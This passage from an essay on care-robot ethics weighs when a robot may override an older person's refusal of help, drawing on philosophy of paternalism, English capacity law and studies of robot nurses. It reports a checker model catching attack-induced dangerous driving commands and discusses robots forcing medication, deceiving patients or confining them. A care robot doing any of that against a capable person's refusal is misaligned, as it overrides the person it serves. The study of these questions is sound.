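The model applied some generated rules badly. In a live test over a video call, it flagged someone cutting a banana as breaking a rule that protected fragile items. Other rules were silly, such as one that barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues point out that even that rule might suit some places, and they recommend that people review a constitution and adapt it to where the robot will work.

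They also propose a separate "safety brain" to check the commands of the robot's main model. They tested part of this idea on seven driving situations in which an earlier attack had made a model give a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. Without rules or special prompting, the second model caught five of the seven commands, and with the best constitutions it caught all seven. However, seven is a small sample, and the test assumed that nobody had tampered with the second model.

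A robot can recognise a dangerous instruction and still be poor at helping in time. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, using ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. In one scenario, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the model has to judge whether telling her would reduce the danger. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each identified the most likely injury in more than 90% of such written scenarios, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%.

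Jindal and colleagues also showed models short generated videos of accidents and asked for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human raters by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second in 56% of the videos. In another test, they gave the models the robot's physical limits, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects it could safely handle. Every model broke the limits in more than 30% of cases.

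Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 together with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), the benchmark measures whether the model that plans a robot's actions refuses unsafe steps, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a human to intervene when uncertain. Parada calls the new planning model the company's safest so far at following safety constraints. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use it for safety-critical work and lists healthcare as an example. A duty to respond when a frail resident falls would seem to involve that kind of work.

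Other researchers doubt that such tests are enough. *ARC* (2026) objects that ASIMOV-Agentic does not settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions, and offers 1,632 tasks of its own. Current models can also fail before any subtle moral question arises. *LEASH* (2026), which tests them as planners for robot arms, left GPT-6 Luna out of its physical tests because the model had moved the arm unpredictably.

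### Where the person's "no" enters

A robot running Winfield's program would approach the fallen person even if she said "leave me alone". The program uses positions and headings, which her words don't change, and it takes account only of how much danger she is in. An article on Robohub acknowledges that such a robot considers only one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions.

As with Marie's walk to the kitchen, counting unwanted help as a harm would not make the fallen person's "no" binding. To make it binding, the designer would have to remove unwanted help from the robot's possible actions before the robot scores them. This would suit the consequence engine well, since it works by ruling actions out, as another Robohub article explains.

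In the Andersons' design, a refusal triggers the calculation, and anyone can look up its weight. Under the MedEthEx rule, a fully autonomous refusal outweighs any harm to the patient, even death. If the refusal is less than fully autonomous, the slightest harm justifies trying again to change the patient's mind. The patient still has some protection, because the worker may only try again and not use force. The eldercare robot can also notify the overseer, which the example above scores at −2 for autonomy even though nobody touches the patient. Because the score is explicit, a family can dispute it if they find it too high or too low.

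A language model can take in more of what the person says. "Leave me alone, I'm doing my exercises" and "leave me alone, I don't want to be a nuisance" are both refusals, but they call for different responses, and a model could detect the difference. How much the refusal counts depends on the robot's rules, and changing a few words in them can reverse the result. If a care robot followed AutoRT's laws, "leave me alone" would be an order, and no law would require the robot to stay, because AutoRT leaves out Asimov's clause against allowing harm through inaction. With that clause restored, the robot would have to disobey the person if she might come to harm. AutoRT's laws also put the robot's own protection above her refusal, which makes little sense for a robot helping someone in their bedroom.

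The generated constitutions do mention consent. One instructs the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", but also not to hesitate to seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe. After the fall, these rules conflict. The first rule on the list prioritises people's safety and well-being, which seems to favour calling for help, but being left alone may be part of her well-being. The model has to resolve the conflict, and may do so differently after an update or if she phrases her refusal differently. A high score on the ASIMOV benchmark would not rule out such inconsistency, because the score measures agreement with people about instructions in general.

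Combining the two approaches may work better. A language model could work out what the person is refusing and why, and the robot could then use a short, fixed ranking like the Andersons' to choose what to do next. The maker could then say in advance how much a refusal counts. But the model would have to judge whether the refusal was fully autonomous, and in the antibiotic cases that judgement alone determined whether the worker should challenge the patient or let him die.

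## When the person refuses help

Most people would say it is wrong to hold down a competent adult and make her swallow a pill that would do her good. Most would also say a passer-by should steer a confused man in pyjamas away from a busy road, even if he objects. Both people are refusing help, so a robot cannot decide what to do from the refusal alone. Under the Andersons' rule for health workers, the response to a refusal depended on whether it was fully autonomous, which a human had to judge. A designer writing such a rule needs to know which refusals have authority, and why.

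### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. One person, X, acts paternalistically towards another, Y, by doing or omitting something if:

1. it interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X does it without Y's consent, and
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

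Suppose a woman has fallen and tells her robot to leave her alone, but the robot calls a neighbour. She has not consented, so the second condition holds. The first is less obvious, because nobody has restrained her. Dworkin finds this condition the hardest to define, and asks whether a wife limits her husband's liberty if she hides her sleeping pills because he may be suicidal. But the woman who fell would normally decide who sees her lying on her kitchen floor, and the robot's call takes that decision away from her.

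The third condition is the hardest to apply, because the robot calls whenever its rule is triggered and has no concern for the woman's welfare. The motive has to come from the people who wrote the rule or switched it on. The call is paternalistic if the designer wrote the rule to protect people who fall, but not, by Dworkin's definition, if a care home switched it on only to avoid being sued, even though the woman gets the same unwanted visitor. People probably adopt most fall rules for several reasons, including the family's peace of mind, and Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" makes his condition too strict.

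A designer can test a rule that lets a robot call for help against a person's wishes by setting aside that person's own good and asking whether the other reasons still justify the rule. If a pan is on fire and a woman refuses to let the robot call the fire brigade, the danger to the people upstairs is reason enough to call. If she has hurt her hip and refuses help, nobody else is in danger, so the rule needs a defence of paternalism, which here means overriding her refusal for her own good.

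The philosopher Jonathan Quong defines paternalism differently in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011). On his account, a person acts paternalistically when they try to benefit someone because of a negative judgement about her ability to manage the situation well for herself, even with the relevant information. Sládeček illustrates this kind of account with a parent who wants a child to eat healthy food and may force the child, offer a reward or stop buying junk food. All three are paternalistic if the parent acts on the belief that the child can't choose sensibly. Offering a reward hardly interferes with anyone's liberty, so Quong's account covers some acts that Dworkin's leaves out.

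When a robot overrides a fallen woman's refusal of help, the robot does not judge that it knows better than she does, and its designer has never met her. The designer may still hold a general view, for example that people who have just fallen tend to underestimate their injuries. Overriding her refusal for that reason seems less insulting if the designer would want the same rule at home, because the designer is then not claiming to know better than she does. A rule that ignores refusals only from people over 75 is harder to defend, because it treats age as a sign of poor judgement.

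Some philosophers doubt that the negative judgement is what makes paternalism wrong. Fox (2019) criticises accounts that find a special insult in it, and it is hard to see why acting on such a judgement should be wrong if the evidence supports it. Robots raise another problem, because one controlled by a language model may press help on people due to a pattern in its training data, without anyone having intended this or thought about it. Nobody would then count as a paternalist under Dworkin's definition or Quong's. *On the expressive theory of paternalism* distinguishes such accounts from those based on an act's effects and those based on what it expresses. A machine that blocks a woman's front door stops her from going out, and blocking her way can express distrust of her whatever the machine's makers intended. Motives matter in deciding whom to blame, but she is stuck indoors either way,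 so the rule needs a justification even if nobody meant to be paternalistic.

### Mill's bridge

The best-known example of justified interference comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. In Dworkin's version, nobody can explain the danger to the man because he speaks only Japanese.

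Soft paternalists accept only this kind of interference, because they think paternalism can be justified only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way (Arneson, 1998, *Paternalism*). Once the man on the bridge knows its condition and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him anyway. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who worked out the soft view in most detail, thought others may give information and point out errors in reasoning, but must then respect a voluntary choice.

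People who retell Mill's bridge example often leave out his view that if the bridge is only risky, the man should be warned and not forcibly stopped. Mill's reason was that only the man himself can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

Most household dangers are risks of this kind. If a robot has just mopped the kitchen and Marie, the 78-year-old with the ulcerated leg, is walking towards the wet floor, she will probably not fall. The robot should tell her that the floor is wet. If she says she knows and keeps walking, a soft paternalist has no further ground for stopping her. Mill allowed the man to be seized only because there was no time to warn him, and a robot that has time to cross a room usually has time to speak. If Marie is deaf, the robot could show her a message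 or switch a light on and off before anyone considers grabbing her, because grabbing her might itself make her fall.

Hard paternalists ask why we should always respect a voluntary choice, even one that ruins the person who makes it. In *Paternalism* (an earlier essay with the same title as his encyclopedia entry), Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill. The first is the utilitarian argument that interference tends to do more harm than good. Dworkin thinks this can support only a presumption against interfering, since in some cases interference will plainly do good. The second appeals to the absolute value of free choice, but Dworkin argues that even this allows some paternalism, such as stopping people from selling themselves into slavery. Arneson goes further in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. He considers Feinberg's arguments against hard paternalism the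 best available, and concludes from their failure that no argument against it succeeds.

### The argument for compelled help

Applied to a robot, the case for ignoring a refusal runs as follows:

1. Serious harm is close at hand.
2. The robot can prevent it.
3. The person's refusal does not make the harm any smaller.
4. Therefore the robot must act despite the refusal.

The argument has some force, because a woman with a broken hip is still injured after she tells the robot to go away. The argument also excludes trivial dangers, so it avoids the worst excess of Asimov's inaction clause, under which the robot would have kept Marie in her chair.

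The first premise is often uncertain when the robot has to act. Someone lying on the floor may have a broken hip or a sore knee, or may be looking for an earring. The refusal is evidence about which it is. A woman who says "leave me alone, I've found it" is much less likely to be seriously injured. The third premise is true of an injury she already has, but a robot that concludes from it that her words are irrelevant ignores some of its best evidence.

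Most robots can do less than the second premise requires. NEO's maker does not claim that the robot can lift a person, and a telephone call prevents harm only if somebody answers and comes. Forced help can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and any estimate of what the robot can prevent should take this into account. A frail man who struggles against a robot's arm may fall, and someone who has been forced once may hide the next fall or lock the robot in a cupboard.

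Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show that acting would prevent harm, but a duty to act requires another premise, that anyone who can prevent serious harm must do so even if the person facing it refuses help. Singer's drowning child does not support this premise, because the child wants to get out of the pond and has not refused help.

### Waiving a duty

If a man promises to drive his neighbour to the airport, she can tell him not to bother. His duty to drive her then ends, rather than being outweighed by her wishes. Lawyers and philosophers say that she has waived it. She can do this because he owed the lift to her. His brother could not release him, and neither could a bystander who thought she would be better off taking the train.

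The main reply to the argument for compelled help is that if designers and deployers owe the duty of assistance to the person the robot serves, that person can waive it. The robot then has no duty to act just because the harm would be large.

English law takes the same view of medical care. In 2002, the High Court considered the case of Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down and wanted her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive. They were unwilling. The court found that she was able to make the decision and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. The doctors' duty of care had not entitled them to continue ventilation once she refused it. Another hospital switched off the ventilator, and she died.

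A waiver covers only what the person means to give up. "Leave me alone" may mean "don't touch me", "don't look at me" or "don't tell my daughter". A woman who doesn't want a robot to pull her up by the arm may be glad if it phones her neighbour. The robot should find out what she is refusing before it treats the whole duty as waived. She can also change her mind, so a refusal at nine o'clock shouldn't stop the robot from offering again at ten, or from coming at once if she calls.

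She can't waive what other people are owed, which is why the burning pan is a different case. But not everyone with an interest in her has a claim. Suppose her daughter bought the robot and set it to report every fall. If the setting doesn't work, the daughter may have a complaint against the company. That complaint gives neither her nor the company authority over her mother's body or home, just as paying for a cleaner wouldn't entitle her to have her mother's bedroom cleaned against her mother's wishes.

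A hard paternalist may reply that people have the power to waive duties owed to them because that power usually serves their interests, and that they should lose it when it plainly doesn't. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry describes one answer, which is that being able to decide for oneself may be part of a person's good, so it can't be left out when judging whether she is better off. On Kantian views, forcing an adult for her own good fails to respect her as a rational agent, even if it turns out well. Neither answer will convince someone who thinks that a life matters more than one decision. With robots, though, even a hard paternalist has to worry about who will identify the exceptional cases. Judging that a person's considered decision is a disaster for her requires knowledge of her values and prospects, and a robot that has trouble telling a fall from a nap is badly placed to make that judgment.

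A more important limit on the reply is that a waiver has authority only if the person knows roughly what she is giving up, acts freely and is able to make the decision. If a man refuses an ambulance because he believes it is 1962 and the driver is his brother, his refusal is probably not a waiver.

### Capacity to decide

Lawyers call the missing ability decision-making capacity. It is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is made. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets out how to judge it. Everyone aged 16 or over has capacity unless someone shows that they lack it. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things:

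- understand the relevant information
- retain it long enough to decide
- use or weigh it
- communicate the decision by any means

The test applies to one decision at one time. Someone may be able to decide what to have for lunch but not whether to sell a house. An infection, low blood sugar or a blow to the head can also remove capacity for an hour or a week. The Act says that nobody lacks capacity merely because they make an unwise decision, and that others must take all practicable steps to help a person decide before concluding that they can't. For an old woman on the kitchen floor, that might mean finding her hearing aid and asking a shorter question.

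A person with a serious mental illness can still be capable of refusing treatment, as a 1994 case shows. A man with paranoid schizophrenia, held in a secure hospital, had gangrene in his foot and refused amputation. He had delusions of a great career in medicine, and the doctors put his chances of surviving without the operation at about 15%. The High Court nevertheless found that he had understood and weighed what they told him about his foot. It forbade them to amputate without his written consent, and he survived.

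If a person lacks capacity, the Act lets others act in that person's "best interests". They must consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose, but they make the final decision. This is called substituted decision-making, and it is at the centre of a dispute about Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Article 12 says that disabled people enjoy legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life" and requires states to give them the support they need to exercise it.

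In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must replace substituted decision-making with support. The committee says that if nobody can find out what a person wants, even after serious efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not the person's best interests. It also rejects tests like the one in the 2005 Act because, in its view, assessors apply them unfairly to disabled people and wrongly assume that they can look into the workings of someone's mind.

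Not every government agrees with the committee. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow substituted decisions as a last resort and with safeguards. Critics of the committee also point to people whose will and preferences conflict. For example, a woman who has said for years that she wants to live may, in a delirium, push away the drip that would save her. It is unclear whether the committee would have her carers follow her earlier statements or her present refusal, and choosing either looks rather like making a decision on her behalf.

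On the points that matter to a robot's designer, the two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Both want the person to get help with deciding before anyone decides for her, and both rule out the simplest program, which would store "has dementia: yes" and then disregard every refusal. They differ on what to do if that help fails. A carer who follows the Act would ask what is best for the woman, treating her wishes as an important part of the answer, while one who follows the committee would ask what she would want. Answering either question takes somebody who knows her or can find out about her.

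### What a robot can tell about capacity

A robot could carry out parts of the test. It could tell the woman that she has been on the floor for twenty minutes, ask what she would do if she still couldn't get up at bedtime, and check later whether she remembers the conversation. A language model could probably do this, and could also detect slurred speech or the same question asked five times.

These signs can mislead in both directions. Some people with dementia give polite, plausible answers that hide how little they have followed. A stroke can take away a man's speech but leave his understanding intact. A woman who is deaf, or who has gone back to speaking her first language, may sound confused to a machine when she isn't. The reasoning can also become circular if designers train a program on cases in which people labelled someone incapable for refusing foolishly. The program will then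 learn to treat disagreement with the robot as a symptom of incapacity, an inference that the rule about unwise decisions forbids.

A robot may also miss pressure from other people. In 1992, the English Court of Appeal heard the case of T, a pregnant woman who had been injured in a car accident and had refused blood transfusions after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The judges upheld the doctors' decision to give her blood, partly because her mother's influence had undermined the refusal. A robot that had heard only T's words would have had no reason to doubt her refusal.

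Even a fairly accurate detector of incapacity would wrongly flag many capable people, because most refusals come from them. Suppose that 5% of refusals are made without capacity, and that a program detects nine in ten of these and wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. Out of 1,000 refusals, it flags 45 of the 50 made without capacity and 95 of the 950 made with it, so about two thirds of the flagged refusals come from people who are able to decide. In a dementia unit where half of 1,000 refusals are made without capacity, only a tenth of the flags would be wrong, but the program would miss 50 refusals by people who could not decide. These figures are invented, but for any detector that wrongly flags some capable people, the share of flags that are wrong rises as incapacity becomes rarer.

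A flag that casts doubt on a person's capacity should not give the robot unlimited authority over them, but it can be a reason to fetch somebody. In T's case, the court said that doctors who doubt whether a refusal is valid should resolve the doubt in favour of preserving life. This is compatible with presuming capacity if the rule applies only while the doctors find out whether the refusal is valid. Similarly, in Mill's bridge example, a soft paternalist may hold the man back only until it is clear whether he knows about the danger.

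A robot that is unsure whether a person can decide for herself could tell her what it has noticed, ask again in simpler words and offer her a choice of people to call. If she chooses nobody, it could still call someone and tell her so, but only if there is a specific sign of incapacity and the harm could be grave. It should not hold her down in the meantime. The call is still an intrusion, and refusing would be pointless if every refusal led to one, so the sign has to be something other than the refusal itself. Once someone fit to judge has talked to her and accepted her decision, the robot should accept it too, until something changes.

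### The case against any paternalism by robots

Liedo (2024) would leave the robot even less to decide. The paper, *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, examines ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project to develop a robot for older people who live at home and do not depend on others for their care. The robot is meant to fetch things, help with eating and drinking, call relatives, lead exercises and collect health information for carers. Liedo concludes that such a robot should never act paternalistically without human supervision.

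Liedo argues in part that ROB-IN's users are competent adults, and that nothing about them justifies setting aside the presumption that they can decide for themselves. If a user loses capacity, she says, the robot is no longer suitable for that user. This simplifies the argument but leaves out the hard cases. A user can lose capacity overnight with a fever and regain it by the weekend. Nobody will collect the robot in between, so it will still be in the house with a user it wasn't designed for.

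Liedo also argues that paternalism by a machine is harder to justify than the same act by a person. If a user should avoid salt, a relative may arguably try to get the salt out of her meals, but Liedo doubts that a robot may. She relies on the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues in *Moral difference between humans and robots* (2022) that humans have a kind of moral reason, which he calls "human-relative", that robots lack. In Liedo's summary, paternalism is permissible only within a certain kind of relationship. A parent may forbid a child to eat too many sweets, but a stranger may not, and a robot can't have the necessary relationship with anybody. In *Don't Save Me, Let Me Die!*, Ho also rejects the more general idea that robots should learn to reason morally as humans do.

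The comparison with the stranger works well for salt and sweets but less well for emergencies, because Mill allowed anyone to pull the man back from the bridge, and few people would limit that to his relatives. A relationship seems necessary for interfering in how someone lives, but not for stopping an accident the person doesn't see coming. Ho's argument therefore gives a robot good reason not to interfere with Marie's eating and walking habits, but it does not show that the robot must let a delirious man walk into traffic.

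Liedo also makes the practical point that the user's family, doctors and carers are still there after a robot is introduced, so nobody needs to delegate conflicts between well-being and autonomy to the machine. She allows the robot to take part in a paternalistic act if people have decided on it and can answer for it. This fits the conclusion about capacity, as long as somebody can be reached. At night there may be nobody, and under a rule that leaves every conflict to people, the robot would then do nothing.

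### How people judge a robot that insists

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, tested what people think of a carer who accepts or rejects a patient's refusal. They analysed answers from 524 volunteers recruited online in Portugal and Brazil. Each participant read one of eight versions of a story set in 2035. Lena, either a nurse or a nursing robot, looks after Mrs M., who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems. Mrs M. refuses her medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then says either that she respects the decision or that she doesn't accept it and Mrs M. will have to take the medicine. Participants rated Lena on scales from 1 to 7.

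| Average rating | Lena accepts the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants found it more acceptable for Lena to respect the refusal, but thought her slightly more competent when she insisted. She also seemed slightly more trustworthy when she insisted, but only if she had talked about benefits. The difference in warmth was large. Whether Lena was a human or a robot made no reliable difference to moral acceptance, but participants held the human more responsible (4.44 versus 3.30).

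The moral scale may exaggerate the preference for accepting the refusal. Its 16 items included whether Lena was "nice" and "sympathetic", and a person can be both while making the wrong decision. Insisting scored above the midpoint, so participants did not condemn it outright. They didn't know what the medicine was for or how ill Mrs M. was. Most were well educated and in good health, and only about one in nine had ever needed care at home.

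Lena only talks in that story. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied the use of force in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*. In their story, a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine. The patient refuses, and the nurse has information suggesting that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse either forcibly medicates the patient or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone.

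Researchers recruited 135 participants for the first experiment in a public library in Espoo, Finland. The participants disapproved of force more than of disobedience. They also rated the robot that used force about one point lower than the human who did so, on a scale from 1 to 7. If the nurse respected the refusal, it made no difference whether the nurse was a robot. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reported this asymmetry in its review.

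Laakasuo and colleagues then tried to eliminate the difference. In an online experiment with 981 participants, they described the nurse as either skilled or error-prone. In a library in central Helsinki, 267 people read that the patient either died suddenly the next day or stayed the same. A final online experiment, with 500 participants, replaced the doctor with an AI in half of the stories. In all three studies, participants judged the robot that used force less favourably than the human who did. They approved of disobedience most when a robot defied an AI doctor. Participants in the first experiment, however, preferred that an error-prone human nurse follow the order, perhaps because they trusted the doctor's judgement more than the nurse's.

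The two sets of results are consistent if people object more to force from a robot than from a human. Soares and colleagues didn't include force in their study and found no difference between human and robot. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Vanderelst and Willems, in which people's objections varied with what the robot did, from repeating a request to medicating by force, and with the patient's condition, from mild vision problems to acute schizophrenia. However, the Finnish story makes force look especially bad because the nurse has reason to think that the patient doesn't need the medicine, so reactions to the story don't show what people would accept if the patient would die without it.

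Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about a robot that medicates a patient by force. Most reacted with fear or aversion. Many were so disturbed by the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Those who needed the most care objected a little less and supposed they would get used to anything, which sounds more like resignation than consent. Some thought a human nurse would be worse because she would understand what she was doing. Many others preferred a human because they could ask her for her reasons and she could ask the doctor. About two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

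Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked 23 people connected with a nursing home (residents, caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders) about a planned robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk with them to the therapy room. All groups agreed that the robot must in the end accept a resident's refusal to go, but every group except the residents said it should first try to motivate the resident. Two relatives wanted it to show some authority, as long as it was polite.

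A therapist explained that staff usually try at least twice, then judge whether a resident is still making up her mind or further attempts are hopeless. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise such nuances. For the walk back, a caregiver put safety first, because some residents can't judge the danger of going alone. This is an exception for residents who lack capacity, although the caregiver didn't use that term. The study covers one home and a robot that participants had mostly only imagined, so it is weak evidence of how many care workers would agree. Still, its participants distinguished between skipping a therapy session and getting lost, as a soft paternalist would.

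### A fall, a pill and a front door

When the woman on the kitchen floor says "leave me alone", the robot asks whether she is hurt and whether she can get up. If she says that her hip hurts but she wants to wait and see, names the day correctly and can explain what she will do if it gets worse, the decision is hers to make, though many doctors would dislike it. The robot should put the telephone and a glass of water within her reach, ask if it may check on her again, and leave. If she believes she is unhurt only because she hasn't noticed that her leg is twisted, the robot should tell her, which even a strict soft paternalist would allow.

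If she can't say where she is, or her answers get stranger, there is a specific reason to doubt her capacity, and lying on the floor for hours can itself cause serious harm. The robot should then call someone and tell her whom it is calling. It should do the same if she stops answering, because silence does not count as refusing help. The decision is harder when she is lucid but frightened, and refuses because she thinks another fall will put her in a care home. She may well be right. The robot can offer to call a friend instead of her family, but if she turns that down too, it should respect her refusal as long as she understands it.

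When someone refuses a pill, there is usually more time to respond. If the user thinks she has already taken today's dose, the robot can show her the record, as someone would warn the man on the bridge. If she finds the tablets unpleasant, like Mrs M., it can explain what they are for and suggest asking the doctor or pharmacist for another form. Then it should stop, and perhaps ask again later. In Zhong and Schmiedel's study, the other participants asked for persuasion but the residents did not, so a robot that argues at every dose would suit the staff better than the person taking the tablets.

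The robot should not crush the tablet into her yoghurt. A kitchen robot could do this easily and without force, but it would take the decision away from her by deceiving her. Dworkin counts lying among the clear cases of interference. Urgency affects how soon a doctor should know that she has missed a dose, which is a reason to agree beforehand on who will be told about insulin and who about painkillers. If she has capacity, the decision remains hers, however urgent the dose. If she has lost capacity, people who know her have to make or support the decision, and a human should carry it out, given what the Finnish studies found about force.

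The last case is a man with dementia who puts on his coat at three in the morning and tells the robot to get out of his way because he is late for work, though he retired twenty years ago. Whether the robot should let him go depends on whether he understands that it is night and freezing, and whether he can find his way home. His diagnosis alone doesn't settle this, since he may still be able to make other decisions, such as to smoke a cigarette on the doorstep. If he doesn't understand his situation or can't find his way home, he resembles the man on the bridge, because he wants to get to work and the walk will not take him there.

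The robot can tell him the time, turn on the lights, ask about his job and offer him breakfast while it wakes his wife or calls the night carer. Telling him that his shift has been cancelled might work better, but it would be a lie, and his family should decide whether they want the robot to lie to him. Locking the door would be worse, because it could trap him in a fire, and confining a person at home may be a deprivation of liberty that needs legal authority.

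If he opens the door before anyone comes, the robot could stand in his way for a minute or let him go out into the cold. The argument for compelled help is strongest here, because the danger is close and grave and he has probably not waived anything. Standing in a doorway is also milder than gripping his arm. A soft paternalist could defend it if help was on the way and the robot moved aside as soon as he pushed or if there was smoke behind him. Liedo would object unless people had agreed to it and someone was supervising. Her condition is reasonable, but the family and carers have to meet it in advance.

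## Help that nobody asked for

The woman on the kitchen floor could say "leave me alone", and Mrs M. could turn down her medicine, but robots can also help without giving the person a chance to refuse. A robot could text a woman's son that she slept badly, move the biscuits to a high shelf, or steady her hand as she lifts a cup. She might not object, because she hasn't noticed or nobody asked her. People can waive only the help they know about, so a designer can't treat her silence as permission.

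### María's monitoring robot

In *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) define robot-mediated paternalism as a robot taking part in an action that is meant to benefit the user, when the user either doesn't know the objective or doesn't want it. The problem can lie in the robot's general purpose, such as healthier eating, or in its methods, such as suggesting recipes, recording routines or alerting someone when the user strays from the plan. A user who wants to eat better may still object to the alerts. Ghosh and colleagues call it "robot-mediated" because human design decisions shape the robot's behaviour.

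This definition is wider than Dworkin's, which requires interference with a person's liberty or autonomy. The extra width helps with covert cases, but it also takes in some harmless ones. If a robot drives around the edge of a rug so that nobody trips on a crease, the user may not know why, but it would be odd to call this paternalism. The route isn't her decision in any important sense, unlike what she eats or who hears about her health.

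The main example is María, an older woman who lives alone and has trouble with her memory, sight and balance after a recent stroke. Her son Matthew lives several hours away and worries that she will have another. She refuses to have a nurse visit or to move to assisted living, so he offers her a robot that monitors her health and sends him alerts. María dislikes the idea of a robot alerting Matthew every time something happens, and says she can take care of herself.

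If Matthew imposes the robot on his mother, Ghosh and colleagues consider its presence alone paternalistic, as well as each alert it sends without her consent. They want mother and son to decide together, but leave open what should happen if the two can't agree, whether her clinician should have a say, and whether Matthew is overprotective because of prejudice about her new impairments.

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, come closer to an answer. Their framework is for robots that keep frail older people company at home, especially people who live alone and have capacity, and it puts autonomy ahead of the robots' other purposes. On that view, María decides whether the robot stays, as long as she has capacity. Matthew's worry is a good reason to raise the subject again, but not to decide for her.

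Suppose María gives in to stop the arguments. The robot sends alerts for six months, and she never mentions them again. Nobody overrides a refusal in that time, but she hasn't agreed to the alerts either, and she may not know how many there have been.

Ghosh and colleagues trace such situations to causes at three levels. The first is how power is distributed among the people involved. Matthew might have the money and the phone app, for instance, and a doctor's opinion may count for more than María's. The second is the design process, in which somebody decides what counts as a benefit. If the designers only measure how quickly relatives learn of a problem, they will probably make the robot report often. The third is the interaction, where the robot sends an alert or gets in María's way. The levels affect one another, so a polite voice would do little for María if the designers never asked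 people like her whether they wanted their relatives to get reports. Ghosh and colleagues planned to turn this analysis into a checklist of questions for designers, because they doubted that one rule would suit every case.

### Why unrequested help can demean

Ghosh and colleagues draw on disability studies, which examines how society treats disabled people. They define ableist paternalism as well-meaning paternalism based on the mistaken assumption that people need help, rescue or guidance just because they are disabled. It can include giving unwanted help, treating disabled adults like children, or dismissing their decisions because they supposedly don't know what they want.

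A familiar example is a stranger who takes hold of a wheelchair and pushes its user across the road. The user may have wanted to cross, and she may get there faster. But the stranger saw the wheelchair and assumed what she needed without asking her. According to the argument, this makes the help demeaning, even if the stranger is kind and the result is good.

The same assumption can shape a whole product. The philosopher Ashley Shew uses the word "technoableism" for the belief that disability is a problem for technology to fix. Liz Jackson, a disabled designer, coined "disability dongle" for an ingenious device that doesn't meet disabled people's needs. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of the stair-climbing wheelchair, which is impressive but impractical and leaves the building as inaccessible as before.

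Some unrequested help is compatible with this argument. A robot that shuts the windows whenever it rains, for example, treats everyone in the household alike. But a robot that cuts up the food of anyone who uses a wheelchair is following a rule based on a stereotype. A designer can ask whether the same rule would make sense for users who aren't disabled and, if not, what the user has said or done to show that she wants the help.

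Some people want others to decide for them. A tired man may be glad if someone else plans his meals, and a woman in pain may not want to choose among six ways of sitting up. In an experiment reported in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), participants could set how much a robot arm helped them grasp an object, and in about a fifth of the trials they kept it at or near full automation. Handing over a decision can be an exercise of autonomy, so a robot that insisted on consulting such people about everything would also be ignoring their wishes.

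Always waiting for a request is also a problem because some people can't make one and others are ashamed to. A man who needs help with every sip of water has to ask dozens of times a day, and he may drink less to avoid asking. A robot that regularly offers him a drink could be more respectful than one that waits to be asked.

These points show that someone may want help without asking for it each time, but not that a designer can tell who does. According to a11y-paradise's summary of *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, a 2026 paper on socially assistive technology, users wanted both more individual control and more collective support, and the same arrangement could empower or oppress them depending on whether they had set its terms. This seems true of María, who might welcome a robot that calls Matthew when she tells it to, but resent it if it called him whenever it calculated that it should.

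### Reports to relatives

A person usually notices when a robot grips her arm, but she may never learn that it has sent a message, and then she has no chance to refuse. A robot's appearance can also mislead her. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot can close its eyes and keep recording through cameras elsewhere in its body.

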